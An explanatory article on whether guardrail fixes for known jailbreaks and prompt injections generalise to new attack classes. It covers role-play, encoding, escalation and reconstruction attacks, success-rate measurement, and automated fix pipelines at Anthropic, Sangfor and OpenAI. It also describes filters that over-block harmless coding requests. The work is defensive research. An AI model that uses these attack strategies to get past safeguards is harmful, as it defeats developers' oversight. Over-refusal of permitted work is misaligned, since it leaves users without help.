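# How far guardrail fixes for known attacks generalise to new ones

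## Guardrails, attack classes and attack success rates

A guardrail is any safeguard meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful output or following hostile instructions. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which generate text in reply to text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers attack their own models to find weak spots, which is called red teaming. When an attack gets through, the developer changes the guardrail (a fix, or patch) and runs the attack again. A better result on the second run shows that the fix works against the attacks tested. Attackers can also use other attacks, and how much the fix helps against those is much less certain.

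### Where a guardrail can sit

A user might ask a bank's customer chat assistant to write an email that imitates the bank and gets people to hand over their passwords.

A request may first go through an input filter, a separate program (often a smaller language model) that scores incoming text and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. The user then usually sees a stock refusal. When a request to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 is blocked, it instead goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

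If the input filter lets the request through, the bank's software adds it to the system prompt, which contains the bank's standing instructions for its assistant, such as to discuss only the bank's own services. The system prompt is the easiest guardrail to change, because the bank can rewrite it in minutes. It is also unreliable, because the model receives the bank's instructions and the user's words as a single text. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, traces many security weaknesses of language models to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

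The next guardrail is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, commonly by having people rate its answers and then adjusting it towards the answers they preferred. This guardrail is stored in the same parameters that the model uses for its other work, rather than in a separate component.

Last, an output filter reads the answer, sometimes while the model is still generating it, and can cut it off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had to rebuild this part. An earlier output filter read only the answer, and testers got past it by having the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent ones, so that the answer made sense only alongside the question. The new filter reads the question and answer together. In the version for live use, a check that needs very little compute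 runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more.

The phishing email reaches the user only if all of these fail. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters, defines an attack against a single filter as successful when the filter returns "allow" and the model's response meets the attacker's harmful goal. (The survey uses "guardrail" only for filters outside the model. The wider sense is more useful here because a developer can respond to the same attack in any of the four places.) The share of attacks a filter misses can therefore be much larger than the share that succeed against the whole system.

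Developers call the stacking of safeguards "defence in depth". In *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say that every current layer is flawed but that the stack is much stronger than any single layer. How much stronger depends on whether the layers fail on the same inputs. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same attacks. NIST warns that filters built on language models may share failures with the models they monitor.

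### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The bank's user is attempting a jailbreak, which is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in text that the model processes, such as a web page or an incoming email, and they make the model act against its user or operator. For example, someone who asks an assistant to summarise their inbox may be attacked by a stranger who wrote one of the messages.

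Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about the security of language models, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The term is still used inconsistently. NIST calls it "direct" prompt injection when the user's own text overrides the system prompt, and "indirect" when a third party plants the instructions. Bengio and colleagues define prompt injection broadly enough to include most jailbreaks.

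A guardrail against jailbreaks can look for dangerous subject matter, but an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, like forwarding a document, and be harmful only because the wrong person gave it. A filter trained to recognise weapons chemistry would therefore miss such an instruction.

### The request, the wrapping and the class

Most jailbreaks have two parts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the base prompt, which states the harmful request plainly, from the transformation an attacker applies to it. For example, the request for the phishing email is a base prompt, and setting it inside a scene from a novel is a transformation. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly observes that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal intact but reorganise the information that expresses it, so that the model can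 still recover the goal. A fix can therefore target either the transformation or the underlying goal, and the two kinds of fix may not generalise equally well.

An attack class is a group of attacks that share a strategy. A single attack is one wrapping around one request, and a variant is an attack of a known class with different wording, encoding or framing. If the user moves the phishing email from a novel to a stage play, that is a variant. If the user translates the request into Zulu, that is another class. The main classes are these:

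- In role-play and fictional framing, the attacker gives the model a character or a story in which the forbidden answer would belong.
- In professional or historical reframing, the attacker presents the request as part of a legitimate job, or as a question about how people did something in the past.
- With encoding and translation, the attacker puts the request into a cipher, an altered spelling or a language that is rare in safety training.
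- Optimised strings come from a search program, which tries sequences of characters, often meaningless to a reader, until one makes the model comply.
- In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves closer to the forbidden one over several turns.

The boundaries between attack classes are partly convention. An attack in a rare language would be a new variant to someone who groups rare languages with ciphers, but a new class to someone who separates them. The strength of a claim that a fix "works on new classes" therefore depends on how the classes were defined.

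NIST gives two explanations for why hand-written jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives, as when role-play sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model learned to read a cipher or a language in its general training but saw little or nothing like it in safety training. On the second explanation, the weakness is inherent, because guardrails cover only part of what a model can do, and each new code or language it learns may be another gap.

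The list of attack classes is also open-ended. Cunningham and colleagues report that two classes got through when Anthropic tested its earlier filters further. One was the disguised answer already described. The other, called reconstruction, scatters pieces of a request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. These attacks can also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in normal use, but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. A jailbroken model may therefore give a worse answer than an unguarded one, and whether that answer counts as a success depends on how success is defined.

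### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the attack obtains the forbidden result. It needs a stated number of tries and a stated judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Per attempt, it is the number of successful tries divided by all tries. Per request, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it in essence as

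$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t\le K:\ J(q_i,y_{it})=1\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ harmful requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on try $t$, $K$ is the number of tries allowed, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. A request counts once if any try works. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that it counts the same whether the attacker needed one try or all $K$.

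A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. An attacker tries five harmful requests four times each. Each time, the model refuses, gives a useless answer, or gives one that would help the attacker.

| Request | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refusal | refusal | useless | harmful |
| B | refusal | useless | refusal | refusal |
| C | refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal |
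| D | useless | refusal | refusal | useless |
| E | refusal | harmful | refusal | useless |

The ASR for the same 20 answers ranges from 0% to 80%, depending on the judge and on how successes are counted. A lenient judge, which counts every answer that is not a refusal, gives an ASR of 35% per attempt (7 of 20). Per request, with four tries allowed, it gives 80%, because every request except C got at least one answer that was not a refusal. A strict judge, which counts only harmful answers, gives 10% per attempt and 40% per request. With one try per request, the lenient judge gives 20% and the strict judge gives 0%.

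Real measurements vary just as widely. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and put them to three small open models. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases gave an ASR of 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. In the sample that the researchers read for one of the models, 31 of 50 answers simply translated the request back into English. Which judge is more lenient also depends on the attack. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the translation attack 62.7% and a fictional-framing attack 0%, while the scoring model gave them 2.7% and 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to check any of the three judges against.

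People also disagree about whether an output counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a researcher presented a set of outputs as jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of them had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

The number of tries affects the attack success rate as much as the judge does. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, 90 tries bring the chance of at least one success to about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues also sent one of their models, Llama 2, the 50 requests without any wrapping. When they sent each request once, the scoring model counted none of the answers as harmful, but when they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one answer that it counted as harmful. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues' figure of about half for the success of prompt injections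 against leading models refers to success within ten attempts.

A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk from a determined attacker, because a method that works once may work again. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer filters and found one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues report this as 0.005 per thousand queries, but that rate does not apply to an attacker who already has the method. Still, no tester found a method that drew answers to all eight questions in comparable detail. Developers fear that breadth most in a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a whole range of harmful requests.

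### False alarms

A guardrail's false negatives are the harmful requests and answers it lets through, and its false positives are the harmless ones it blocks. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking harmless requests, whether a filter or the model itself does it. ASR doesn't measure over-refusal, so a chatbot that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

Developers choose how to balance the two kinds of error. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" so that fewer harmful ones slip through. Anthropic says in a companion post that the filters will sometimes block uses they are not intended to block, such as debugging and log analysis. Better filters can improve the balance. The safeguards on Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, give fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though Anthropic says they still trigger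 more readily than those on Opus 5, another of its models. Filters can flag very little ordinary traffic. Those that Cunningham and colleagues tested on a month of live use flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation.

### Two ways for a fix to fail

Fable 5 is also a clear example of the problem. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. The company maintained that weaker models could do the same things and that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, but it trained a new filter against the technique. The filter blocks the technique in over 99% of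 cases but, by Anthropic's account, flags more harmless coding requests than before. Access returned on July 1.

We can infer very little from the 99% figure alone about how the fix would affect the ASR of attacks nobody has tried. It measures only the technique the filter was made to stop, and Anthropic's announcement gives no such figure for any other. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. That is some reassurance about the system as a whole, but it does not show how well the new filter works against other techniques. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks.

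A fix may overfit, meaning that it performs well against the attacks used to build it but not against new ones. Yin and colleagues see this risk in filters trained on collections of known jailbreaks, because such filters can learn accidental features of the examples.

A fix may also cause a regression, which is a case handled correctly before a change and wrongly after it. One example is a harmless coding request that the old Fable 5 filter allowed and the new one flags. Regressions can also help attackers. In its system card (a published test report) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model resisted misuse better than its predecessor overall but was slightly more vulnerable to harmful system prompts and to words placed at the start of its own answer.

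The obvious way to reduce overfitting is to make the guardrail cover more, but Yin and colleagues warn that broader coverage can make filters refuse more harmless requests. A developer who looks only at ASR on known attacks may miss both problems. For example, the bank's filter could block every phishing request on the test list, miss the same requests when they are reworded, and refuse to tell a customer how to report a phishing email.

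## How a fix is built from observed attacks

Filters often miss attacks that look unlike their training data. For example, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) ran a small test of Llama Guard, a filter made by Meta, using 100 harmful requests, each disguised in three ways. The filter caught 50% of the requests inside a role-play template, 20% of those hidden in computer code and 12% of those in a simple encoding.

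A developer who finds such a gap can collect attacks that worked, generate many similar ones, choose which guardrail to change, decide how readily it should block, deploy the change and test again. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should rely more on this cycle, because attackers had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, measures how well different fixes block a whole class of attacks when the developer has observed only a few examples. The models in it are now old, but Anthropic adopted the method in 2025, and a Chinese company has since automated most of a similar cycle.

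### Collecting attacks

RapidResponseBench starts after this step. It supplies a few successful attacks, on the assumption that a developer can recognise a harmful answer some time after the model gives it.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists several ways to find such attacks. The company pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. It also runs stronger classifiers over finished conversations, which can be slower because no user is waiting.

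Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the cycle at Sangfor Technologies, which sells a filter for chatbots. Its staff gather new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and forums. They also need to catch harmful requests that look ordinary but concern a topic missing from the filter's training, such as help with gambling. For these, the software turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then computes how far the conversation lies from the training data:

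$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in \mathrm{NN}_{10}(x)}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\bigr)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of conversation $x$, and the sum runs over its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. The software keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores, groups similar ones, and passes a group to staff once it contains 30 conversations.

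OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker meant to find attacks before outsiders do. It targets the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which reads web pages and acts on them for the user. OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning that rewards successful injections. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the injection before submitting it. Outside attackers cannot read that reasoning. The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

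*DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter on the output of an attacking program that keeps changing during the training. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of the harmful examples across nine benchmarks. Whatever the method, developers cannot build a fix from an attack that nobody has found.

### From one attack to a thousand

A filter trained on a single attack is very likely to overfit. If its only training example is a request for a phishing email written as a scene in a novel, the filter might learn to block novels, phishing, or some phrase that happened to be in the prompt.

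Peng and colleagues address this with a method they call jailbreak proliferation. They give the language model Llama 3.1 70B the observed attack and a different harmful request. The model summarises the attack's strategy, then writes a new attack that applies it to the new request. They make 1,000 such attempts for each strategy, spread over many requests. The request changes each time while the strategy stays roughly the same, so the training examples have only the strategy in common.

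The copies vary in quality. Peng and colleagues show a failed one in which a request about making a bomb has become a question about making a household warning signal, which is harmless but still labelled harmful. They report many failures of this sort, but their training sets held about 1,000 copies per strategy, so they apparently discarded few.

Even so, proliferation helped a lot. Peng and colleagues compared it with repeating the observed attack until the training set was just as large. Their best fix left an average ASR of 12% across known strategies and unseen variants with repetition, and about 1.3% with proliferation to 1,000 attempts per strategy. Since the training sets were the same size, the gain must have come from variety. Using a more capable model to generate the attempts mattered less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut the best fix's ASR by about 40%,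 although some more capable models did worse than less capable ones. The switch barely helped the other fixes.

Sangfor's software works out rewriting rules from at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique, then applies them to both harmful and harmless requests. Each round produces about 4,000 samples, half of them harmless. Peng and colleagues instead took their harmless examples from ordinary chatbot traffic. Most of those presumably had no wrapping, so their filters could do well by treating wrapping as a sign of harm. Sangfor's harmless samples discourage that shortcut because they are wrapped too. Before its role-play fix, Sangfor's filter caught 97% of the harmful conversations in the role-play test but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After the fix, it caught about 98% of the harmful conversations and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

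The quality of the copies is limited by the model that writes them. The automated cycle closed 14 of the 15 new threats that Sangfor faced between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate the samples write such languages badly, and Sangfor's staff took over after two failed rounds.

Attackers can also tamper with this step. *Rapid Poison* describes prompt injections that put poisoned samples into the filter's training set, so that the updated filter blocks harmless text with a chosen feature or lets jailbreaks through. Sangfor has a person confirm each threat before a round begins, partly to make poisoning harder. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), by contrast, describes a guardrail that searches weekly or monthly for new attack datasets and papers, with no human involved.

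### Five kinds of fix

The input filter in RapidResponseBench is Llama Guard 2. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the collected attacks and their copies to strengthen this system:

- **Generated text patterns.** A regular expression, or regex, describes a pattern of characters, such as five digits in a row. For each attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a regex, and a program checks that it matches the attack and none of a set of harmless prompts. If it fails, Claude gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. The system then blocks any prompt that matches any of the patterns.
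- **A classifier on embeddings.** A small model turns each prompt into an embedding $\phi(x)$. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, then learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and estimates the probability of an attack as $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot\phi(x)+b)})$. In training, each harmless prompt counts five times as much as each attack.
- **A fine-tuned guard model.** Peng and colleagues train Llama Guard 2 further on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. They use a method that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones as they were.
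- **A guard with similar examples.** Llama Guard 2 stays as it is. For every incoming prompt, the system looks up the five most similar known attacks by embedding and places them in the guard's input as examples.
- **A defensive suffix.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a short reminder to go after the user's prompt, and revises it until the main model refuses the attack but still answers a harmless prompt. The system stores many such suffixes and picks one by comparing the incoming prompt with the known attacks.

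Of these fixes, only the suffix acts on the main model's behaviour, while the others decide whether the prompt reaches the model. Peng and colleagues left out output filters because checking the answer delays it. However, some attacks are much easier to recognise when the answer is checked too, as Anthropic found with disguised chemical names.

### Setting the blocking threshold

Lowering the blocking threshold can reduce ASR even if the guard has become no better at recognising attacks. Peng and colleagues therefore set the fine-tuned guard's threshold so that the system refuses the same share of harmless prompts as before. In essence, they choose $\tau$ so that

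$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[s_{\mathrm{new}}(x_j)>\tau\right]=r_{\mathrm{old}}$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are harmless prompts, $s_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the updated guard's score and $r_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the old refusal rate. If the old system refused 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the developer sorts those prompts by their new scores and puts the threshold just below the 20th highest. Any fall in ASR then has to come from better separation of attacks from harmless prompts.

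How well this works depends on how closely the harmless prompts resemble real traffic. Peng and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and set the threshold on the training data. The test also used WildChat, and the fine-tuned guard refused slightly more than before. They acknowledge that some of its good performance probably came from adapting to WildChat in particular. The bank's customers write differently, so the same threshold might block more of their questions.

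### One example per strategy

Peng and colleagues tested the fixes with six attack strategies, each in a known form and as an unseen variant:

| Strategy | Form used to build the fix | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewriting the request | Adds translated, misspelled or garbled words |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a table or program to complete | The request sits inside a paragraph to complete |
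| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Adds another instruction that conflicts with refusing |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of harmful answers | Contains more examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation escalates gradually | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | The request is in one of two codes | The request is in a third code |

Each attack strategy was run on three sets of 100 harmful requests: one to build the fixes, one to test them against the known forms and one to test them against the variants. No request appeared in more than one set, so a fix could not succeed by memorising requests. The main models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and a larger Llama model judged which attacks had succeeded. Many-shot attacks never worked on GPT-4o, so that pairing was dropped.

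Peng and colleagues report that, given one example of each attack strategy, the fine-tuned guard reduced ASR by an average of 99.6% on the known forms and 93.6% on the variants (more than 240-fold and more than 15-fold). Of every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before the fix, about 4 still succeeded if they took a known form and about 64 if they were variants. The remaining share was therefore about 16 times as large for variants, even with the best of the five fixes.

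Regex came close to the guard on the known forms, with a cut of more than 15-fold after one example. On the variants, regex and the embedding classifier both lost much more of their effect than the guard did. The reason is fairly clear for regex, since a pattern that matches a code made of digits cannot match one made of dots and dashes, and a misspelling can defeat a pattern that matches a particular word. Peng and colleagues told Claude to write patterns that would generalise, but the program checked them only against the attacks it already had.

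The fine-tuned guard probably did better because it started as a language model with some general knowledge of harmful requests. Such a model may still treat a request as the same when it is moved from a table into a paragraph. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the results on proliferation. Varied copies cut the guard's ASR about ninefold but only halved that of the embedding classifier and of regex, where each added pattern mostly covers one more exact form.

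The defensive suffix sometimes did better on the variants than on the known forms. This may be because a general reminder of the model's principles depends less on the exact form of the attack. But the suffix gained little from more copies and ended with a higher ASR than the fine-tuned guard.

### How new the variants were

Every fix was built using an example of each of the six strategies, so the benchmark has no held-out attack class. The 15-fold cut is therefore evidence only about new versions of known strategies.

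Some of the variants also reused techniques from the training attacks. The encoded version of Crescendo combines gradual escalation with encoding. The training attacks included both techniques, but not together. The translations, misspellings and random characters added to PAIR were already part of the ReNeLLM attacks in the training data. A guard that had learned to detect these techniques separately was better prepared for the variants.

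Peng and colleagues also tested the updated guard on a fixed set of variants they chose themselves, and nobody revised the attacks that failed. They describe the variants as simulating what real jailbreakers do, but a real jailbreaker can keep changing an attack until it works, so the result is weak evidence of how the guard would hold up against an adaptive attacker. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the method may be able to design attacks around it, and leave that to further research.

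In 2025, Anthropic ran a more realistic test using about 16,000 prompts that human red-teamers had written against an early version of its filters, split by date. Training the filter on copies of attacks from the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. But the red-teamers wrote all the prompts against the old filter, and people tend to reuse what works, so many of the later attacks probably closely resembled earlier ones. The test therefore shows how the fix would perform if attackers kept using similar methods.

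Sangfor's records give some idea of how much a fix for one class of threat helps against another. The company fixed six threats one after another, and Ming and colleagues tested each version of the filter on all six. They used the F1 score, $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of harmful conversations caught, $FP$ the number of harmless ones flagged, and $FN$ the number of harmful ones missed. The scores are percentages, so a perfect filter gets 100.

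| Threat, in order of fixing | F1 before any fix | F1 after the other fixes | F1 after its own fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | – | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

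Earlier fixes for other threats raised the scores by only 3 to 11 points. After five fixes, two of them for other jailbreak techniques, the filter still had a serious weakness against requests written in mathematical symbols. The fixes generalised much better to other attacks that used the same technique. When Ming and colleagues tested the final filter on published attacks with the same three jailbreak techniques that were not used in its training, it scored between 92 and 97.

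Anthropic is more optimistic about new classes of attack. It expects its filters to become more robust over time because it found in earlier research that defending against one category of jailbreak could also help against entirely new ones. Anthropic's and Sangfor's systems differ in size and subject, and F1 also counts false alarms, so both findings can be true. Still, Sangfor's results show that defending against one category does not always help against new ones.

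### Deployment and retesting

Sangfor's software deploys a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and its score on any earlier threat falls by no more than 5 points. If the version scores below 90 on the new threat, the software generates new training data. A version in between gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed attacks more than false alarms.

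In each round, the company trains a new filter on the data kept from all rounds so far, so that it can discard a bad version and still cover old threats. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes keeping old threats covered by training a separate filter for each new threat, leaving existing filters unchanged, and updating only the component that chooses which filter checks an input.

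A round at Sangfor takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff worked by hand. Anthropic needs 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, though deployment can add days. These times matter because attackers can use a jailbreak until the fix is live. Peng and colleagues point out that quick fixes suit harms that take many exchanges with the model, but may be inadequate where a single answer can do great damage. Anthropic's plan relies on the assumption that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

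Retesting may also reveal a problem that more examples will not solve. Anthropic allows weeks or months for a new design when an attack exposes a fundamental weakness. It redesigned its filters in response to the tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and also because the earlier filters had added 23% to the computing needed to run the model.

### Repairing the model itself

A better filter does not make the model behind it less vulnerable, so to repair the model, a developer has to train it further. The simplest way is to fine-tune it on refusals of requests that got through, such as harmful questions rephrased in the past tense. OpenAI retrains the Atlas agent on prompt injections from its automated attacker, giving priority to those that still work. It also uses these attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. OpenAI released one such update in December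 2025 but did not publish success rates from before or after it.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weak point in refusal training. People cannot rate every answer a model gives in training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to some kinds of harmful answer, further training can make the main model worse.

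ARES looks for failures in both the main model and the reward model. A third language model, the Safety Mentor, builds each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. For example, a security trainer might ask for a sample phishing email to use as a teaching case. The Safety Mentor also writes one harmful and one safe answer to each attack. The main model answers the attack, and a judge scores its answer from 0 (safe) to 5. The reward model scores the two prepared answers, which shows whether it can tell them apart.

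For the first 500 rounds, the Safety Mentor picks its ingredients at random. After that, it favours ingredients that have exposed failures. When an ingredient with weight $w$ contributes to a successful attack, its new weight is

$$w'=\min\left(w\left(1+0.2\,\frac{s_{\mathrm{judge}}}{5}+0.2\,\min\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{rm}}}{40},1\right)\right),\,0.15\right)$$

where $s_{\mathrm{judge}}$ is the judge's score and $s_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is the reward model's. The weight therefore grows most, by up to 40%, when the answer is very harmful and the reward model likes it. The cap of 0.15 stops any one ingredient from taking over. The category that contains the ingredient also gains weight, which encourages the Safety Mentor to try related ones.

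Liang and colleagues first repair the reward model by training it on the cases that fooled it. They then train the main model against the repaired reward model, using the attacks that had drawn harmful answers. Both stages include general examples and harmless requests that sound dangerous, to limit damage to the model's usefulness. The process took about 13 hours on eight graphics processors for a main model of 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

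Repairing both models seems to help. When only the main model was repaired, using 3,000 attacks, 86% of answers to HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, were safe. When both were repaired, 91% were safe with only 2,000 attacks, and 95% with 4,000.

Liang and colleagues then red-teamed the repaired system again. The rate at which red-teaming found vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3%, which they take as evidence that the repair was comprehensive. They do not state whether the attacker was the same, but they name no new one and describe no change to its ingredients, so it was most likely the Safety Mentor again. If so, the same program wrote both the attacks used for the repair and the attacks used to test it. It could still favour whatever worked, but only within the same list of topics, personas, goals and tactics. An attacker with a strategy outside that list might find vulnerabilities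 at a much higher rate.

The public benchmarks are a better check on this, because the Safety Mentor did not write them. After the safety repair, the model's unsafe answers fell from 25% to 5% on HarmBench and from 21% to 3% on StrongReject, another set of harmful requests. Those are about fivefold and sevenfold reductions, compared with almost fifteenfold in the second round of red-teaming. The comparison is rough, partly because ARES also counts a failure of the reward model alone as a vulnerability. Still, the repair clearly helped against attacks from other sources, though apparently by less than the red-teaming figure suggests.

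Both benchmarks are fixed lists. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that ARES covers only single-turn text and was not designed to stop optimised strings. The failures that remained after the repair were often ambiguous requests, where people could disagree about whether an answer would be harmful. Liang and colleagues advise against trying to remove all these failures, because the model would then refuse too many harmless requests.

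## What success rates before and after a fix measure

Suppose the bank collects 100 prompts that each got its assistant to write a phishing email. It changes a guardrail and runs the same prompts again, and 40 still work. The bank can't conclude that the fix cut its attack success rate by 60%, because some of the prompts would have failed on the second run without any fix, and new attackers may use prompts that look nothing like these. Simple arithmetic is enough to roughly estimate most of these errors, and several have a standard correction.

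### Attacks that worked once

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. A prompt that works only one time in five may get into the bank's collection by luck and will probably fail on the second run.

Let $p$ be the chance that an attack succeeds on a single try. If people try many attacks once each and the bank keeps the ones that work, the expected share of those that work again is

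$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the attacks that people tried. If $p$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, then $\mathbb{E}[p]=1/2$ and $\mathbb{E}[p^2]=1/3$, so the share is 2/3. The ASR drops from 100% to about 67% although nobody has changed the system.

The drop can be much larger. If people try each attack ten times and add to the bank any that works at least once, more weak attacks get in, and only 54% work on the next try. If every attack has a 5% chance of working, the attack success rate appears to fall from 100% to 5% without any fix.

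The correction is to rerun the unfixed system as well, on the same prompts and with the same number of tries. If the fixed system has an ASR of $a$ and the unfixed system's new ASR is $b$, the fix reduced the ASR by $1-a/b$. In the bank's case $a$ is 40%, so if $b$ is 67%, the fix cut the ASR by 40%, not 60%.

The two runs should happen at about the same time, because companies often change their hosted models without notice. This is one reason *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, used only models that anyone can download.

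Both runs should also use the same attack program. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 30 published jailbreaks into working programs. For five of them, the ASR averaged 86.3% when the agents could consult the original code and 66.5% when they had only the paper. A developer who tested with the first version before a fix and the second version after it would see the ASR fall by about 20 points even if the fix had no effect.

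If the old system is no longer available, the developer can compare the fixed system with similar systems that received no fix over the same period, though these may differ in other ways.

Running the unfixed system again does not correct for where the attacks came from. People found them by attacking that system, and nobody has yet searched for attacks on the fixed one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. If a fixed system behaves like a more robust model, the success rate of attacks found on the unfixed system will understate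 that of attacks made for the fixed one.

### Several tries per attack

A fix can greatly reduce the chance of success per try and still leave a patient attacker likely to succeed. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

How much a fix helps against such an attacker depends on the starting point as well as the size of the cut:

| Per try, before | Per try, after | Within 100 tries, before | Within 100 tries, after |
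|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 2% | 1% | 87% | 63% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 63% | 10% |

Cutting an attack's success rate from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1% is a tenfold reduction either way, but only the cut to 0.1% makes success unlikely for someone with 100 tries.

Success rates before and after a fix aren't comparable if the two runs allow different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. One method sampled 392 answers to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most harmful, and succeeded if that answer passed the judge. The other sampled one answer. Their attack success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively. But a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so much of that gap could come from the extra tries. Similarly, a red team that spends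 a week on the old system and an hour on the new one will probably report a lower success rate on the new one.

Retrying a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 such requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers more random than usual. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, with a different judge.

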